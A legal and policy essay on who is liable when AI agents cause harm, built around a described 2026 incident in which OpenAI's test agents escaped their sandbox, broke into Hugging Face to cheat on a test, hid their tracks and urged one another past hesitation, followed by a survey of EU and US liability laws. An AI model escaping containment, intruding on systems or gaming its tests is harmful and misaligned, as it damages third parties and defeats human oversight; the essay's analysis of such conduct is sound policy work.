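In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, and had turned off some of their usual safeguards for the test. AI agents running on those models escaped the isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test. They obtained a limited amount of private data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls this a "warning shot" and describes "dangerous actions that no human directed". *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) reports that outside investigators found around 700 agents took part.

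The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) had no doubt that a person who knowingly did this would have committed a crime, but it is much less clear that anyone committed one here.

### Why hacking laws did not fit

The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation. Nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended that. Hugging Face's own chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent" by OpenAI, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, from the Institute for Law & AI, compares telling an AI to follow the law today to telling a cow to follow it. The agents could not commit the crime either, because the law imposes its duties on persons.

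Respondeat superior is strict, but a prosecutor still has to start with an employee who committed a crime. According to a ruling quoted in Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter*, corporate guilt "depends on the wrongful intent of specific employees". English law has the same difficulty. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the basic offence in the Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires an intention to gain unauthorised access. The firm sees a possible gap in the law where a company carelessly or recklessly releases a system that can do real damage.

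Some American lawyers think prosecutors already have a plausible case. In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) rely on a provision of the hacking law that covers anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and recklessly causes damage. They argue that it could be reckless to run a very capable hacking model with its safeguards off and some connection to the internet. They cite United States v. Morris (1991), where an appeals court upheld the conviction of a man whose self-copying program spread through university, government and military computers without further direction from him. In a 2021 case, a court let a claim proceed against Porsche over a remote software update that had unintentionally damaged a car.

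The weakness in this argument is that recklessness is enough only for the damage, while the access itself must still be intentional. Morris released a program designed to enter other people's computers, and Porsche meant to send its update, but OpenAI was trying to contain its agents. The two precedents would be much more useful against a company that deliberately sent an agent to probe other people's systems. An executive order of June 2026 directs the US attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, but it does not change what prosecutors have to prove.

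Deaths would be easier to prosecute, because some homicide offences require only recklessness or gross negligence, but the cases collected in Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?* suggest that prosecutors need good evidence that someone knew of the danger. Indiana charged Ford with reckless homicide after three people died in a Pinto whose fuel tank caught fire, but the jury acquitted the company. When a self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company and charged the distracted backup driver. A California jury convicted Marjorie Knoller of murder and manslaughter after her dogs killed a neighbour. People had repeatedly warned her about the dogs, which had threatened people or other dogs or been out of control in about 30 earlier incidents.

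When a user commits a crime with an AI's help, prosecutors have a human offender, and the company might be an accomplice. AI Law Wiki's *News May 12 2026* (2026) reports that Florida's attorney general has announced a criminal investigation of OpenAI over the Florida State University shooting. But an accomplice must generally intend to help the crime succeed. Just Security contrasts Backpage, a classified-advertising site, with FedEx. Backpage's staff rewrote prostitution advertisements to disguise them, and five of its officers pleaded guilty or were convicted at trial. FedEx allegedly kept shipping drugs for illegal online pharmacies after repeated warnings, but it treated them like any other customer, and prosecutors dropped the case four days into the trial. A company that offers a general-purpose chatbot looks more like FedEx than Backpage.

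### What happened instead

Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. Delangue later asked OpenAI to publish the agents' records and to provide $100 million worth of computing power, and The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* reported that OpenAI had agreed to neither. Hugging Face did not sue, and it worked with OpenAI to repair the damage. Slabe thinks this was a rational choice for a smaller company that depends on good relations with the rest of the industry.

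OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own tests. Anthropic found that its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations, two of which had not noticed. Cohen and colleagues explain that the test environments were connected to the internet by mistake. Meta made a similar disclosure in August. OpenAI has since admitted that its agents also broke into a nonpublic part of an Australian government Medicare portal and leaked images belonging to 53 ChatGPT users, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*.

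Hugging Face has not sued OpenAI over the breach, but a nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, did so in San Francisco on 29 September. It asked the court to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). The suit is civil, but it uses California's computer-crime statute, which applies to anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer system or causes someone else to. It also relies on the California rule that a developer cannot defend itself by saying that its AI acted autonomously (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*). OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

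That rule removes an excuse, but the nonprofit presumably must still show that OpenAI acted knowingly. The complaint therefore alleges that OpenAI knew hundreds of rogue agents were running without proper safeguards and failed to rein them in, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. Although the complaint's slogan is that OpenAI is responsible for its agents' conduct, the claim may well depend on what OpenAI's own people knew and did.

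Public authorities have mostly used powers that don't require a crime. In August, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records of the breach (Stan, 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*). Alabama then subpoenaed the company under its consumer-protection laws. California followed in October (Law360, *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks*), and Delaware's justice department had done the same by early November (Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*). The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces federal consumer-protection law, confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic (CBS News, 2026, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*).

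The European Union may go further. Its AI Office sent both companies requests for information after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*). Formal investigations could open in December and lead to fines of up to 3 percent of annual sales (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Lawyers disagree about whether the EU's AI Act covers the incidents (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). One argument against coverage is that the Act exempts research, which might include tests of unreleased models.

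OpenAI may not have had to report the intrusion under American law. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, examined new laws in California, New York and Illinois. Most incidents that companies must report under these laws involve death, injury or enormous damage. The only category that might fit is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena thought the increased risk would be the hardest part to establish. IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* also concludes that the incident probably fell below the reporting thresholds.

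Both conclusions are somewhat less certain than they look. Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, when nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. Slabe, writing after OpenAI published its findings in August, says the agents were trying to cover their tracks. That makes it easier to establish deception, but not to establish the increased risk of catastrophe.

### Two ways to create a crime

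One remedy is to treat the AI's conduct as the company's own. Mihailis Diamantis would do this in criminal law under the same two conditions he uses for vicarious liability, control and benefit. As Slabe describes the proposal, courts would infer the company's state of mind from patterns of harmful conduct. *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, posted on the forum LessWrong soon after the intrusion, goes further and would make whoever deploys a model liable, in both criminal and civil law, as if they had done what the model did. If a crime requires intent, the court would ask whether the AI had it, even if nobody at the company did.

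Darryl Slabe, an Australian former lawyer and policy adviser, proposes a new offence modelled on the UK crime of failing to prevent fraud. If a company's AI caused enough harm, the company would be guilty of its own failure to prevent it, unless it proved that it had taken reasonable precautions. Slabe also cites the Dotterweich and Park cases as American precedents.

| | Diamantis | LessWrong proposal | Slabe |
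|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct | AI does something criminal | AI does something criminal | AI causes harm above a set threshold |
| Mental element | Inferred from patterns of conduct | The AI's own intent | None |
| Who is liable | Company that controls the AI and benefits from it | Whoever deploys the AI | Company that developed and deployed it, even if only internally |
| Effect of good precautions | No defence | No defence | Complete defence, if the company proves them |

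The choice of defendant matters when one company runs another's model. If Google ran Kimi, which another company built, the LessWrong proposal would make Google responsible for what the model did, but Slabe's offence would not, because Google did not develop it. Congress could easily widen the offence's definition to cover companies that run a model they did not develop, but it would then have to decide which precautions to expect from a company that has never seen how the model was trained.

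### Testing them on the intrusion

Under the LessWrong proposal, OpenAI would probably be guilty. The agents entered systems without permission. In the reasoning that OpenAI published, one agent wrote that this was "arguably unauthorized" but carried on because the access served its goal. A prosecutor would treat the same statement from an employee as close to a confession.

Diamantis' version is slightly harder to apply. OpenAI ran the agents on its own systems and could shut them down, which looks like control, but for days it didn't know what they were doing. The agents also brought the company no obvious benefit, since cheating spoils a test. That may not matter much, because a potential benefit is enough when an employee commits the offense.

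Slabe's offence would apply to OpenAI's internal testing, since he counts a company's internal use of a system as deployment. Whether OpenAI had committed it would depend on how much harm the offence requires, and Slabe gives no figure. Nobody was hurt, and Arnold and Llerena describe the financial harm as limited. Delangue's request for $100 million of computing power is not an estimate of what Hugging Face lost. A threshold as high as the $1 billion in damage used in the state reporting laws would exclude this intrusion and nearly every other one.

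If the harm did meet the threshold, OpenAI would have to prove that its precautions were reasonable. It could point to the isolated environment and the repairs it made in early July, after the agents' activity caused an outage. But OpenAI itself reports that an internal team had seen agents communicating and reaching the internet without permission in late May. The people handling the July outage did not grasp what this meant, and testing resumed. OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, eight days after the agents got into Hugging Face's systems and three days after Hugging Face announced the breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reads the company's technical report as showing that it missed several warnings and failed to act on them. On these facts the defence would probably fail.

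The evidence from OpenAI's later review of its training data is harder to judge. Using improved monitoring, the company found that complex cheating had become more common while it was training a model that contributed to the incident. This counts against OpenAI only if a reasonable developer would have looked for such cheating at the time. The appeal judges in Bemba's case warned against judging with hindsight, and a jury trying Slabe's offence would need the same warning.

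Suppose a more careful laboratory runs the same test. Its staff check that the environment is sealed, hire outsiders to try to break out of it, and investigate every odd event in earlier runs. They watch the agents live and have the authority to stop them. The agents still find a flaw that nobody knew about and break into Hugging Face, and the staff shut them down within an hour.

Attribution would make this laboratory guilty of the same crime as OpenAI, though perhaps with a smaller fine. Under Slabe's offence, it would avoid conviction if it could prove what it had done to prevent the harm. But if civil liability required negligence, Hugging Face would still have to pay for its own clean-up, which is why Slabe has some sympathy for strict liability in tort. Combining strict liability with Slabe's offence would make the careful laboratory pay damages without convicting it, which seems sensible.

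Neither remedy covers agents that escape but harm nobody. Slabe would leave such cases to regulation, under which a company could be penalised for missing a reporting deadline or skipping a required audit.

### Guilt without fault

A commenter on the LessWrong proposal objected that if a dog bites someone, its owner should pay the medical bills, but it would be "frankly deranged" to treat the owner as having bitten the victim. The proposal's author replied that an AI is more like an employee than a dog. The Hilton case shows that this is a fair point about American federal law. If a company can be guilty despite its best efforts to control a human employee, it seems odd to exempt it when it uses software instead.

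Another commenter doubted that the comparison was very useful, because prosecutors seldom charge a company over a single offence by a junior employee and probably would not have charged OpenAI if one of its employees had hacked Hugging Face. Someone replied that prosecutors could have charged the employee, who would also have lost their job. Both have a point. Prosecutors can be lenient with companies partly because they usually have a guilty individual to punish, and here they had none.

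Slabe objects to no-fault conviction on other grounds. The US Supreme Court has largely confined strict criminal liability to regulatory crimes with modest penalties. Convicting a company that could prove it did everything right would also make a conviction less of a disgrace, and might discourage useful work. The LessWrong author answers that companies would normally pay fines, and that the aim is to make them invest enough in safeguards to keep those fines far below their profits. But a fine that a careful company is expected to pay occasionally is more like a tax, and it is hard to see why imposing it requires a criminal court.

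Slabe's offence carries some of the same risk. A careful company that kept poor records could be convicted, because prosecutors would not have to prove carelessness. Slabe accepts this reversal of the usual burden of proof because the company has the evidence. This argument is good when the defendant is a large laboratory that logs everything its agents do, but weaker when it is a start-up.

### Whose intent?

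Both versions of attribution require a court to find a guilty mind in a machine, or in the company through the machine, which could be difficult. In the Hugging Face records, one agent wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm to real systems, and paused. Another agent then told it to go ahead and gave it a six-minute deadline. Hundreds of agents were involved, and some hesitated while others continued, so a prosecutor could probably find both guilty and innocent reasoning in the logs. It is also uncertain how far a model's written reasoning reflects the causes of its behaviour.

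Diamantis relies on patterns rather than on any one remark. Hugging Face alone recorded more than 17,000 events during the attack, so there would be plenty to examine in this case. Slabe thinks such a pattern will often be difficult to prove, and notes that METR, one of the groups that investigated the agents, has described how complex and expensive such an investigation would be. There may also be no pattern, as in the purchasing example, where the court would have only a single forgery to consider.

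Removing intent, as Slabe does, makes the offence easier to prove but also much broader. It would cover an agent that wipes a hospital's records by mistake as well as one that breaks in to steal them, if the harm was equally serious. This breadth is defensible because the company's failing may be the same in both cases, and the conviction would be for that failing. Judges would have to sentence the company for its poor precautions and not for burglary or theft. Germany's separate supervision offence for commanders works similarly.

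### Can paperwork become a defence?

*We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* mainly objects that a defence based on precautions rewards companies for "bureaucratic processes that render them blameless", so they would spend money on looking careful. Advice from law firms since the intrusion gives this worry some support. Cohen and colleagues suggest that companies consider documenting every decision about safeguards before they make it, including who approved it, because a documented risk analysis can be an effective defence to a charge of recklessness. A company could follow all of this advice and still run the same test.

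Good records can hurt a company too. A record showing that an engineer warned of escapes in May would be strong evidence for the prosecution in a trial about what happened in July. Slabe expects a prosecution to become a public "trial of the safeguards", in which the company would have to show that its safeguards worked, not just that it had written them down. The Ultra Electronics case offers some support for this view, since the company's written policies did not reduce its culpability.

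Somebody has to decide which precautions are reasonable, and that is harder for AI than for bribery. On bribery, British companies can draw on official guidance and decades of ordinary business practice. There is much less agreement about how to contain an AI that can find flaws its makers have missed. Until there is more agreement, juries would have to choose between expert witnesses, and much of the expertise is in the companies that might be on trial. Slabe's offence would work better if a regulator first published minimum standards for tests like OpenAI's. A company that ignored them would then have little chance of an acquittal.

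### Do fines add anything to damages?

One LessWrong commenter repeatedly asked for a case in which criminal liability would deter a company but existing remedies would not. The commenter thought the threat of a lawsuit from the victim was already a bigger deterrent than an uncertain prosecution. The Hugging Face intrusion is a reasonable answer. The victim chose not to sue, for commercial reasons that many of OpenAI's other business partners would share. Damages cannot deter much if victims never sue for them, but a prosecutor can bring a case even when the victim does not sue.

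Slabe adds that damages only move money from one party to another. A conviction publicly condemns the company, and the court could also order it to withdraw a model or put it on probation while it builds a proper compliance programme. For a company with OpenAI's resources, those orders would probably matter more than a fine.

Civil law can do some of this already. The nonprofit's suit asks for a court order against further hacking, and attorneys general can investigate without waiting for a victim. Only criminal law offers an official judgment that the company did something wrong. The value of that judgment depends on how much a conviction would worry the company's customers, investors and staff. Slabe accepts that prosecutions of this kind rarely end in convictions, but hopes the offence would change industry practice anyway. It would be hard to check whether it had, as it is with Britain's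 failure-to-prevent offences.

Some commenters would punish the model instead of imposing a fine. If it committed a serious crime, nobody could run it or closely related models for a set period, and its developer would have to retrain it and show that it was safer. The developer would lose revenue, and the ban would also cover models that anyone can download. The objection was that thousands of businesses could lose products they had built on the model because of something strange that happened in someone else's test.

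## Which kind of liability are legislators choosing for AI?

Legislators have mostly chosen standing duties. The new laws on advanced AI in Europe and the United States require developers to publish safety plans, test their models or report serious incidents, and let a public authority penalise those that don't. They seldom give injured people new grounds to sue. The main exception is the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies from 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers of defective software pay for certain kinds of harm, however careful they were. A similar bill in the US Senate has made no visible progress since September 2025.

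### Europe's two liability directives

The AI Liability Directive, one of two liability laws the European Commission proposed in September 2022, would have kept fault as the basis of liability. A claimant would have had to show that a developer or deployer had breached a duty of care meant to prevent that kind of harm, and that the AI's output had caused the damage. If the breach had probably influenced the output, the court would have presumed that it had, unless the defendant proved otherwise. Courts could also have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems, and presumed a breach of duty if they refused.

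This was liability for failure to prevent, with a presumption that helped claimants on causation, the hardest point to prove. If the law had required a deception test for purchasing agents and the careless developer had skipped it, the supplier might not have had to prove what the test would have found. For AI outside the high-risk category, though, the presumption applied only if the court thought the causal link excessively difficult to prove.

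The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. Axel Voss, the German politician who led the European Parliament's work on the proposal, accused the Commission of choosing legal uncertainty. Opponents thought the proposal overlapped too much with the AI Act and the revised Product Liability Directive, but the latter covers a much narrower range of losses, so the withdrawal left a gap.

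That other proposal became the revised Product Liability Directive, which replaces a 1985 law. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

Under the directive, software is now a product whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and an AI developer counts as its manufacturer. According to Axios, the directive makes it easier to claim for harm from defective commercial AI software. Free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity is exempt.

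Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Judges consider how people will foreseeably use it, which safety rules apply, and whether it can keep learning after release. This test makes the directive somewhat narrower than liability for harmful output, since a court could decide that nobody is entitled to expect a chatbot to be right about everything. A safer version does not by itself make the older one defective, which partly addresses Ramakrishnan's worry that every improved model would make the developers of competing models negligent.

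Under the directive, a manufacturer can usually defend itself by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it released the product. It loses this defence if the defect came from a software update, or from the lack of a necessary safety update, while the product was still under its control. A developer that runs a model on its own servers keeps that control for as long as the model is available.

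The Law Commission's example of a household robot that injures an infant shows how much the rules on proof could help. In negligence, the family lose if the makers took all reasonable precautions. Under the directive, they first have to make their claim plausible, after which the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court presumes a defect in any of these situations:

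- the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence;
- the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm;
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during ordinary or foreseeable use.

A robot striking a baby while cleaning is probably an obvious malfunction. If the case is so technical that proof remains excessively difficult even after disclosure, the court presumes a defect or a causal link once the family shows that it is likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

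The directive would leave the family in this example much better off than negligence law would, but it would give the supplier nothing. It compensates only human beings, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data. It doesn't cover property or data used for work, or financial loss on its own. The supplier is a company that has lost $1 million, so it would still have to rely on national law. The AI Liability Directive would have helped it with such a claim, if national law allowed one.

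### The state-of-the-art defence

A manufacturer can still avoid liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Lawyers call this the state-of-the-art or development-risk defence. It could be the directive's most important rule for AI, since developers often cannot explain why a model malfunctioned.

The defence is narrower than it sounds. In a 1997 case against the United Kingdom over the older directive, the EU's Court of Justice held that the defence is judged against the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time. It is not enough for a developer to show that its competitors would have missed the fault too. The new directive also covers knowledge that became available while the product was still under the manufacturer's control. If researchers publish a way to detect a kind of deception in March, a developer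 still running the model in June cannot rely on what was known when it released the model in January.

A harder question is whether the defence requires the general risk to be undiscoverable, or only the defect in the particular product. Developers know that models sometimes deceive people, but they may have no way of finding out that a particular model will do so in a particular situation. An English judge faced a similar problem in A v National Blood Authority (2001), brought by patients who had caught hepatitis C from transfusions. Doctors knew that some donated blood carried the infection, but for part of the period no test could identify the infected bags. The judge held that the defence was not available once the risk was known, even if nobody could detect the defect in the individual product.

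If European courts took the same view of AI, the defence would cover only kinds of failure that nobody had foreseen. Even a careful developer would then be liable for most familiar kinds of misbehaviour, and the directive would come close to imposing liability for the output. But courts might instead treat a model's fault as a question of design and ask whether anyone could have discovered it, because every copy of a model is the same, whereas a bad bag of blood differs from the rest. Member states can also exclude the defence. Finland and Luxembourg did so entirely under the old directive, and the new one lets countries keep such rules or add them for particular categories of product.

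### The AI Act as a standing duty

The EU's AI Act works differently, because a developer can break it without hurting anyone. Since August 2025, companies that release general-purpose models have had to document them, give information to businesses that build on them, and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most capable models must also test them (including by trying to make them misbehave), reduce any serious risks, protect the models from theft, and report serious incidents.

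The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but only if the breach was intentional or negligent. A standing duty can therefore depend on fault without depending on harm. The lucky developer, whose untested agent never forges anything, could be fined if the Act required testing for a model that capable.

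The AI Act gives victims no right to damages. But under the Product Liability Directive, a product that breaches a mandatory product safety requirement is presumed defective, so an injured person could sometimes use a developer's breach of the Act in a civil claim. Courts have not yet decided whether the Act's duties for general-purpose models count as such requirements.

### American states: plans, reports and audits

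In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill's successor, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026 and has no general duty of care. It requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

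New York followed a similar path. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in 2025 would have banned releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought it closer to California's law and reduced the maximum penalty for a first violation to $1 million. The final version takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, takes effect on the same day. It will also require large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028.

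These laws penalise a lapse before anyone is hurt, but the developer largely sets its own standard. A developer that commits to a deception test in its framework and then skips it has broken SB 53, but one that never committed to the test may not have broken the law. Illinois's audits should make broken commitments easier to detect. The EU's rules, as written, are more demanding because they require the developer to reduce the risk.

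The state laws also cover only very large disasters. California's definition of catastrophic risk requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Theft by an unsupervised AI can count, including theft by false pretences, which fairly describes what the purchasing agent did, but a $1 million loss is a thousandth of the damage threshold.

California's AB 316, also in force since January 2026, stops defendants from arguing in their defense that their AI caused the harm autonomously. It creates no new duty or right to sue, and whether the claimant has to prove fault depends on the type of claim.

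Bills that would impose strict liability have been less successful. Rhode Island's S 358, a 2025 bill that did not pass, would have made developers strictly liable when a model injured someone other than its user through conduct that would be negligent, an intentional wrong or a crime if a person had done it. Of these bills, it comes closest to treating the AI like a human clerk. The supplier would have to prove the forgery and the loss, and the developer's tests would be no defence, although the parties might argue over whether a purely financial loss is an "injury".

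### Safe harbours

Some bills would instead reduce liability for developers that meet stated requirements. The most generous was Illinois's SB 3444, which OpenAI supported. Fortune (2026) reported that it would have protected frontier developers from liability when AI killed or seriously injured 100 or more people or caused over $1 billion in property damage, including through chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. To qualify, a developer would have had to publish a safety protocol and a transparency report, and it could not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

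Oddly, the threshold would let a developer be sued if its carelessness killed one person but not if it killed 100. One argument for the threshold is that no company could pay for a disaster on that scale or easily insure against it, so the threat of damages adds little deterrence, while the prospect of ruin might drive away investors. OpenAI also preferred common rules to a patchwork of state laws. Anthropic opposed the bill, and Cesar Fernandez, a member of its policy team, called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". Illinois enacted SB 315 instead.

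SB 3444 required little of developers in return for protection, since a published plan can be a bad one. California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, was meant to avoid this problem by requiring certification. Private bodies approved by the state would have set safety standards and certified models that met them. In its original form, the bill gave the developer of a certified model a defence against claims for injury and property damage. Supporters, including the nonprofit Fathom, argued that specialist certifiers could update their standards faster than a legislature could. The risk was that developers would choose whichever certifier was easiest to satisfy. The bill did not become law.

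The RISE Act, a federal bill Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would create a safe harbour for developers of AI used by professionals such as doctors and lawyers. A developer would be immune from civil suits over the AI's errors if it published a detailed description of the model and the instructions governing its behaviour, and kept both up to date. It would have 30 days to update these documents after discovering a new way the model fails. It would lose the immunity for recklessness or deliberate misconduct, but not for ordinary carelessness.

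The case for this exchange is that a doctor who knows a tool's weaknesses can guard against them. A patient harmed by a bad diagnosis could still sue the doctor for malpractice. But if the doctor used the tool sensibly and the developer built it carelessly, the patient might have no claim against either.

Texas has enacted a modest safe harbour. Its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, bans a short list of deliberate misuses, such as building AI to encourage self-harm. A company has a defence if it discovers a violation through its own testing, or if it has an internal review process and substantially complies with the risk-management framework of the US standards institute, NIST. The defence applies only to penalties sought by the state's attorney general, so it does not reduce victims' rights.

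*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) makes the general case against blanket safe harbours. It discusses a proposal for a federal body that would evaluate models before release but could not block them. It argues that because this check is so weak, developers' other obligations would have no force unless developers remained liable for severe harm. This argument seems right for a safe harbour that developers can earn by publishing documents. A defence that required good tests, and covered only the risks those tests measured, would be easier to justify.

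### Competing bills in Congress

The AI LEAD Act is the main federal attempt to let victims sue. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it on 29 September 2025. In the announcement on Hawley's Senate office website, Durbin said the bill would force companies to design for safety by "opening the courtroom and allowing victims to sue." PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* page still lists the bill as introduced.

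The *AI LEAD Act*, a 2025 U.S. Senate bill, combines both forms of liability. A claimant could win by proving careless design, inadequate warnings or a broken promise about the product. The developer would also be strictly liable for harm from a defective and unreasonably dangerous system, even if the developer had "exercised all possible care". For a careless-design claim, the claimant would usually have to identify a reasonable alternative design, unless the existing one is manifestly unreasonable. A court could infer a defect from the accident itself if such accidents ordinarily result from defects.

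The bill defines design to include the choice of training data, testing, and unexpected behaviours that appear in the system, which makes it hard for a developer to argue that forgery was never part of the design. The bill contains no safe harbour or general state-of-the-art defence. Following safety regulations would count in the developer's favour but would not guarantee that it won. For claims about warnings, however, the claimant must prove that the developer knew of the risk or should have foreseen it.

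Unlike the European directive, the bill covers financial and reputational harm, and the claimant does not need to have bought anything from the developer. The supplier's $1 million loss therefore seems to qualify. But the section on who may sue lists the attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals, but not companies. The bill refers elsewhere to harm to businesses, so the omission may be a drafting mistake, but it could still prevent the supplier from suing.

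According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, the bill would apply to any suit filed after enactment, even if the harm occurred earlier, which raises questions of fairness. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* notes that the bill would override state law only where the two conflict. States could therefore keep stronger protections.

The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, takes the other approach. It was introduced on 23 July and sent to two committees (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). By mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee that summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

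The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that meets federal minimum requirements, and to pay for a yearly audit. All frontier developers would have to report critical incidents within 72 hours. Those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also need a licensed outside body to assess whether their safeguards are adequate. Penalties would reach $1 million per violation per day. The Commerce Department could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

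Safeguards would be adequate if the model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. This standard resembles negligence but could be more lenient. Suppose a model has expected benefits of $10 billion and an expected catastrophic loss of $1 billion, and a $10 million test would halve that loss. The model would meet the standard without the test because its benefits still exceed the risk. A court applying negligence would ask why the developer had not spent the $10 million. Commerce could close this gap through its minimum requirements.

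The bill gives victims no right to sue a developer for breaking these duties. Its safe harbour protects the licensed assessors, so an assessor that carelessly approved a model is immune if a catastrophe follows. The only exception is for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which the victim must prove by clear and convincing evidence. The immunity may be necessary to persuade anyone to do the work, because a single claim could bankrupt a small assessor. But it also leaves victims with one fewer possible defendant, and the main risk to a careless assessor is losing its licence.

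The bill would also override state laws that impose new duties on developers concerning disclosure, audits and incident reports about catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. An earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, limited its override to three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called that draft the best federal framework yet proposed but thought its sweeping override made it harmful on balance. The FRONTIER Act's override covers only disclosure, audits and incident reports, but it has no end date. The act preserves generally applicable laws, which should include negligence. A state strict-liability statute might also survive, since it would not require any of these.

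### Anthropic's draft

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. It also relies on standing duties, but weaker ones. Outside evaluators would check developers' models and report an imminent risk within 72 hours. They would register with the Commerce Department, but they would not need a licence and no federal standards would govern their work. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) quotes Charlie Bullock's prediction that evaluators would compete to offer the least bothersome audits at the lowest price.

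To block a model, Commerce would have to persuade a federal court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The court would have to weigh the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the draft made him "viscerally angry" and pointed out that it did not tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model available. Hashim does credit the draft with better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on security and on models that escape containment.

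*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a reply from Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, who said the draft "preserves the role of state common law on liability" and does not absolve companies. Cimino also defended the court's role as a guard against abuse of the power to halt a model. Mowshowitz thought a court case would be too slow for a danger that might be irreversible, and wanted the government to be able to stop the model first and argue about it later.

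Cimino's point about liability is accurate for damages, but Hashim reports that the draft would also stop state courts from suspending a model on catastrophic-risk grounds. A victim could then still seek compensation but might be unable to get a court order to prevent the next disaster. Anthropic has said it will rewrite the section on state laws because the wording was "not precise enough" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

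### What the dominant pattern leaves to victims

The main laws and bills compare as follows:

| Law or bill | Status, early December 2026 | Trigger | Developer's fault needed? | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Product Liability Directive | Applies from 9 December | Harm from a defect | No | Victim, helped by presumptions |
| EU AI Liability Directive | Withdrawn in 2025 | Harm from an output after a lapse | Yes | Victim, helped by presumptions |
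| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | In force | Breach of duty | Yes, for fines | Commission |
| California SB 53 | In force | Breach of duty | Usually no | Attorney general |
| New York RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 | Effective January 2027 | Breach of duty | Usually no | State authorities |
| California AB 316 | In force | None (removes a defence) | Depends on the claim | Victim |
| Rhode Island S 358 | Not passed | Injury from the AI's wrongful conduct | No | Victim |
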